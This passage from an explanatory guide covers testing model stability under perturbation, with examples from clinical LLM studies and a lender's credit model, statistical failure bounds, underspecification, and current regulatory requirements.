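Ramaswamy and colleagues also used one standard prompt that required the model to choose one of four letters. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that this exam-like format caused some of the failures. Its two studies gave conflicting results about the remedy. In one, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points. In the other, letting the model answer freely slightly lowered accuracy, and the best results came from natural messages with a forced choice. A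 sweep that keeps the prompt format fixed can't settle whether the format caused failures, even if it varies many patients.

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues ran another sweep in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026). They gave three models 705 dental X-rays, each with twelve prompts, for a total of 25,380 runs at temperature 0. Ten prompts included different combinations of race and sex, one listed both as "Not stated", and one left out both fields. The table shows how often the recommended treatment became more or less invasive.

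| Model | Labels replaced "Not stated" | Fields removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9% | 2.3% |

In every model, removing two empty fields changed more recommendations than varying the race and sex labels did. The flip rates in the first column, which reach 8 per cent, are therefore no evidence that the labels mattered.

On average, GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for white patients. The difference was 0.05 of a step on a five-step scale, equivalent to one extra step for about one patient in 20. The choice of model mattered far more. With no labels, Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in about 84 per cent of the X-rays, while Claude did so in 2.6 per cent.

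### Check that the meaning is the same

If a rewording changes the meaning of a message, a change in the advice may be correct. Such rewordings caused some of the false alarms in the tests by Terragni's group.

The safest variants come from rules that can't affect the meaning. Sclar and colleagues wrote their rules by hand for this reason, and changed the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" but never the words. Handwritten rules work for format, but nobody can write them for every way a patient might describe a rash.

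When a sweep changes wording, someone who knows the subject has to read the variants. In one example of uncertain language, Gourabathina and colleagues change "I've developed a rash" to "I think I've developed a rash". They treat the two as clinically equivalent, but a doctor could reasonably respond differently to a patient who isn't sure there is a rash. They did exclude conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping the patients' gender.

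A few bad variants can account for much of a small effect. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 rewordings change the meaning, and the advice rightly changes for half of them. Those 25 changes are included in the 60 extra flips, so the real effect of rewording is 3.5 points instead of 6.0.

The hospital can ask clinicians to review all 102 flipped pairs, mixed with a random sample of unflipped pairs. The clinicians shouldn't see the model's advice, because knowing that it changed could influence their judgement. The unflipped pairs are included because the meaning of some messages may have changed while the advice wrongly stayed the same.

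### When a second model writes or grades the variants

A language model can write thousands of variants quickly, but it may change more than the tester asked for. In the results from Gourabathina and colleagues, the four changes written by a language model had the four largest effects on home-management advice. Tone and gender may matter more than typing errors and capitals, or the model may also have dropped a detail or smoothed the patient's writing style, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Having the same model write the harmless paraphrases can help distinguish these explanations.

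Llama-3-8B wrote the variants, was one of the four models under test, and labelled every model's replies, so a quirk of the model could affect all three stages of the experiment. The tester can reduce this risk by using a different model for each job and including some variants written by real patients.

Grading errors look like instability. If the grader mislabels 3 per cent of replies at random, two replies with identical advice will get different labels 5.8 per cent of the time. Subtracting the rerun noise removes most of this, because the reruns go through the same grader. The subtraction leaves the true effect multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the random error rate, so an effect of 6.0 points would appear as 5.3. The correction fails if the errors aren't random. For example, a grader might misread replies to colourful messages more often because those replies are more emotional.

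Swapping the grader is a quick check. Hua and colleagues did this on the science test and got almost the same average scores from two judges. But one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, looked four times as sensitive to the template when it judged its own answers, with a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

The hospital should also grade the replies in the way it will use them. If a clinician reads every reply, the grader can accept different phrasings. But if software searches for the exact words "see a clinician", a reply of "please get this checked today" is a failure, because the patient may never get the appointment.

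## Decide whether the evidence supports high-stakes use

The lender has swept its credit model, repaired it and tested it again on new applicants. A manager must now decide whether the model may refuse people loans without human review. The manager probably didn't run the tests, so the decision depends on what the testers write down.

### What the testers must report

Here is such a report for an invented model. The lender used to apply its limit of 0.025 on score changes only to the latest bill, and now applies it to all six monthly bills.

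| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with checksums of the model file and of the code that prepares its inputs. Decision threshold 0.23. |
| Requirement, fixed before the first run | Errors of up to 3,000 dollars in each bill move the score by at most 0.025. At most 0.2% of applicants may fail, and at most 0.5% of any listed group. |
| Population | A random sample of the past year's applicants, with extra random samples from three groups. The lender used none of them to train or repair the model. |
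| Ranges | 3,000 dollars, because 95% of 500 corrected bills differed from the originals by less than that. |
| Combinations | All six bills at once, in 100 random combinations per applicant. No other inputs changed. |
| Failure rate | An upper limit of 0.19% overall. The next table gives the groups. |
| Worst-case search | A solver found a change of 0.11 for applicants whose latest bill exceeds their credit limit. It proved that no change elsewhere exceeds 0.04. |
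| Known failures | Those applicants go to a credit officer, as does anyone with a missing repayment status or a score between 0.205 and 0.255. |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Without a checksum, nobody can show that the model in use is the one the lender tested.

The failure rates cover only applicants whom the model would decide on alone, so the report must also give the share referred to a credit officer, which here is 14 per cent. Otherwise a lender could make any model look stable by referring all the difficult cases.

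### A conditional approval

The zero-failure bound no longer works once some applicants have failed. For k failures among n applicants, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would happen only 1 per cent of the time:

Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.01, summed over j from 0 to k

For low rates, this gives a limit of about 4.6/n for no failures, 6.6/n for one, 8.4/n for two and 10.0/n for three. The lender uses 1 per cent instead of the usual 5 for each limit so that all four limits it reports hold together with at least 96 per cent confidence.

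| Applicants | Tested | Failed | Upper limit | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500 | 2 | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Under 25 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.44% | 0.5% |
| Over 60 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.31% | 0.5% |
| Less than a year with the lender | 1,500 | 4 | 0.77% | 0.5% |

The manager approves the model on the condition that applicants who have been with the lender for less than a year also go to a credit officer. Only 0.27 per cent of them failed, so their true failure rate may well be acceptable, but the sample is too small to show it. The approval covers only version 4.2 and expires after a year.

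One more failure, making three among the 4,500, would have raised the overall limit to 0.22 per cent, and the lender could not have used the model.

It seems arbitrary for a decision to depend on one applicant, but this happens because the sample is small. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, a quarter of what the lender allows, would have a 39 per cent chance of failing three or more of 4,500 tests. With 20,000 tests, the lender could accept up to 25 failures, and the same model would almost certainly pass because it would fail about ten. The lender has to choose the sample size beforehand, though, because adding applicants until the limit drops below 0.2 per cent gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

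### What a clean sweep leaves unknown

Adel and colleagues distinguish whether a system solves the user's problem from whether it meets its specification. A sweep addresses only the second. Suppose a recession doubles every borrower's risk of default. The model still gives a score of 0.15 to a customer whose probability of default is now 0.30, so the lender expects to earn 800 dollars on the loan but loses 700 on average. Sweeps of the same rows before and during the recession would give identical results, because a sweep uses no information about who defaulted.

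The ranges in a sweep usually come from past data, and new customers may fall outside them. If the lender starts offering credit limits of 2 million dollars, twice the largest in its records, a tree model will give those customers the same scores as otherwise identical customers whose limits are just above its highest threshold for the limit. The scores would be very stable, even though the training data included no loans that large.

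A tester also cannot change a variable that nobody recorded. Hall thought data on debt relative to income would improve the credit model. Without such data, two applicants with identical records get identical scores even if one has just lost her job.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can also do equally well in testing and behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish these models, so which one gets used may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

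A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every customer in the data, and that the outcome equals both. Then every model of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

predicts perfectly, whatever the value of w. If a new kind of customer arrives with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is w. Two models with perfect test scores could therefore predict 0 and 1 for the same person. A sweep that changes x₁ alone would reveal the difference. A sweep that uses only realistic rows would not, because in realistic rows the two inputs always move together.

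D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a fault in the data that misleads every model. In an earlier study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in those data, so any model trained only for accuracy would learn to use them. If the data are at fault in this way, two identically trained models should have the same defects.

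In their own experiments, they varied choices such as the random seed in otherwise identical training of production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Ordinary test scores stayed about the same, but in every application these choices affected how the models did on tests of specific behaviour, including tests that compare a row with its perturbed copies.

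A sweep's results therefore apply only to the trained model it tested, not to others from the same procedure. The lender can take advantage of this by training several equally accurate models, sweeping them all and keeping the most stable. It should then test that model on new rows, because its stability in the sweep may have been luck. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), which presents a method for training models that agree on familiar data and differ elsewhere, similarly warns that a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident.

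### Artificial and natural changes

Testing a model with artificial changes is useful only if real changes affect it in a similar way. Much of the research on this concerns image models. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as differences between collections of photographs.

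A newer study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), found a closer link. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, running each one on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, and on photographs that software had altered in 15 ways. The table shows how closely the models' results on the two kinds of photograph were correlated.

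| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. A correlation of 0.759 means the artificial results account for about 58 per cent of the variance between models in real conditions. For fog, the figure is only 12 per cent. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, so testers can't simply choose the change that looks most like the real thing.

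The correlations may also partly reflect general ability, because a model that labels street scenes well tends to do better on both kinds of photograph. A high correlation shows only that the models rank similarly on both kinds, so every model could still do far worse in real snow than in artificial snow.

The lender can check its artificial changes against natural ones, because it has 500 corrected bills. It runs the model on the original and corrected versions of each record, then compares the score changes with those from artificial errors of the same size. If the real corrections move the scores much further, the artificial errors differ from real ones in a way that affects the scores. For example, clerks may make most of their mistakes on unusual accounts, where the model is least stable.

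### What rules and standards ask for

As of December 2026, neither the US guidance on bank models, nor the robustness article of the EU's AI Act, nor the ISO/IEC series on neural networks prescribes how many tests to run or what share of combinations to cover. A single number would be hard to justify, because the lower the tolerated failure rate, the more tests are needed to support it.

American bank supervisors used to be more specific about the tests they wanted. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advised banks, where appropriate, to check that small changes in inputs kept outputs within an expected range. It recommended varying several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values.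 If validation revealed significant deficiencies, a bank was to use the model "only under very tight constraints", or not at all, until it had resolved them. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text from the Federal Reserve no longer mentions sensitivity analysis. It ties the rigour of testing to a model's complexity and materiality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before finishing its validation, while paying extra attention to the model's limitations and applying suitable controls. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

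It also excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank using a language model like the hospital's. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its requirement is vague. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a figure for robustness. It leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks and directs the Commission to encourage their development.

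Article 15 doesn't apply yet. An amendment published in July on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, moved the start date of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI for credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Act will cover most systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender that introduces a model in 2026 and leaves it unchanged may never have to meet Article 15.

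Technical standards may set more precise requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, and providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards bodies, deals only with neural networks, so it doesn't formally cover the lender's trees, although most of its advice would apply to them. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview, and part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers mathematical proof. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical methods, is a draft, and voting on it has closed, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue page.

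The draft requires much of what the lender's report contains. Testers must set a threshold before the assessment, justify it, and cover the system's intended uses "as much as possible". They must test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones, and repeat the tests more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking stability after moving to different hardware, because changing numerical precision can alter a network's outputs.

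Its pass rule is weak, however. A system counts as robust against a given perturbation if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A model that passes all four of its tests has a measured failure rate of zero, even though its true rate could be above 50 per cent. The draft does require complete and representative test data, which four cases would hardly provide, but the pass rule should still use an upper limit on the true failure rate instead of the measured rate.

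Official requirements for sensitivity analysis don't guarantee good analyses. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) notes that European and US guidelines already prescribed sensitivity analysis for regulatory work such as impact assessments. Yet the paper cites a finding that in 2014 only 4% of modelling papers with a sensitivity analysis used a global method.

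### How much testing the stakes justify

Running the credit model costs little, but heavy testing also requires people to agree on requirements, trace failures and review doubtful cases. A hospital has to pay clinicians to read pairs of messages. Delay can cost even more, because the old model stays in use. If a new model would prevent 50 defaults a month, at $7,700 each, a three-month delay for testing would cost the lender about $1.2 million.

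A large number of tests can also give false assurance. Hall's million random rows lay on a single line, and in the earlier example a million copies of 100 customers provided about as much information as 500 independent tests. A manager who hears only that the model passed a million tests can't tell whether the tests had either fault.

These are good reasons to match the effort to the stakes, as the Federal Reserve also advises. Suppose a sweep and the repairs that follow cost 40,000 dollars and reduce wrong decisions from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent of applications. If each wrong decision costs 300 dollars, a lender with 200,000 applications a year would avoid 800 of them and save 240,000 dollars. A lender with 2,000 applications would avoid eight and save 2,400 dollars, so it would do better to have a person check the doubtful cases.

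But this calculation counts only the lender's losses. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home, and a patient who wrongly stays at home may die, so even a rarely used model may need thorough testing. The lender can reduce the cost of delay by letting credit officers use the new model's scores as advice while the tests continue. This still carries some risk, because busy officers may simply follow the scores.

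### Audit the analysts' assumptions

Before approving the model, the manager should also question the choices that the testers made before they ran any tests. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) provides a seven-rule checklist for this. It covers the assumptions behind the model and the analysis, as well as the model's inputs, and asks whose interests they serve. The questions in the right-hand column apply the rules to the lender.

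| Rule | Question for the lender's testers |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Are you advertising 900,000 runs when you tested 9,000 applicants? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Why did the other inputs stay fixed while the bills changed? |
| Look for hidden or exaggerated uncertainty | Do the 500 corrected bills include only the mistakes that somebody noticed? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before others do | Would the decision change if a default cost less than 7,700 dollars? |
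| Be transparent | Can an outsider repeat the tests? |
| Do the right sums | Does the tolerance allow for applicants' losses as well as the lender's? |
| Do a thorough sensitivity analysis | Which inputs have you never changed together? |

The cost of a default determines where the lender should set its threshold. If a default costs 5,000 dollars instead of 7,700, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 2,300/7,300, or 0.315, so it should raise the threshold from 0.23 to 0.315. The band of scores that go to a credit officer would move to between 0.29 and 0.34, and the model would decide alone on everyone in the old band. The sweep left those applicants out, so the failure rates in the report would no longer apply.

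Lo Piano and colleagues show the value of such questions with PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score. But some countries have excluded more than 5 per cent of potential participants, such as recent immigrants or pupils with special needs. Weaker students also tend not to take part, which could bias a country's result by far more than the standard error. The lender's upper limit of 0.19 per cent similarly leaves out the 14 per cent of applicants who go to a credit officer. If the officers rely on the unstable scores, referral does little to protect those applicants.

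Testers are badly placed to audit their own work. Both the old and the new American guidance call for critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get the model changed. Lo Piano and colleagues would also involve the people the model affects.

The checklist has no pass mark, and someone who dislikes a decision can always find another assumption to question. Lo Piano and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment. An objection should therefore count for more if the critic can show that a different, equally defensible assumption would change the decision.

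The lender can check this by running the analysis with every defensible combination of choices instead of just one, as Lo Piano and colleagues suggest. With three possible tolerances, three sizes of data error and two definitions of a new customer, there are 18 versions of the report. If 17 of them lead to approval, the manager can be fairly confident that the decision doesn't depend on the testers' choices. If only nine do, the manager should find out which choice changes the result and settle it before approving the model.
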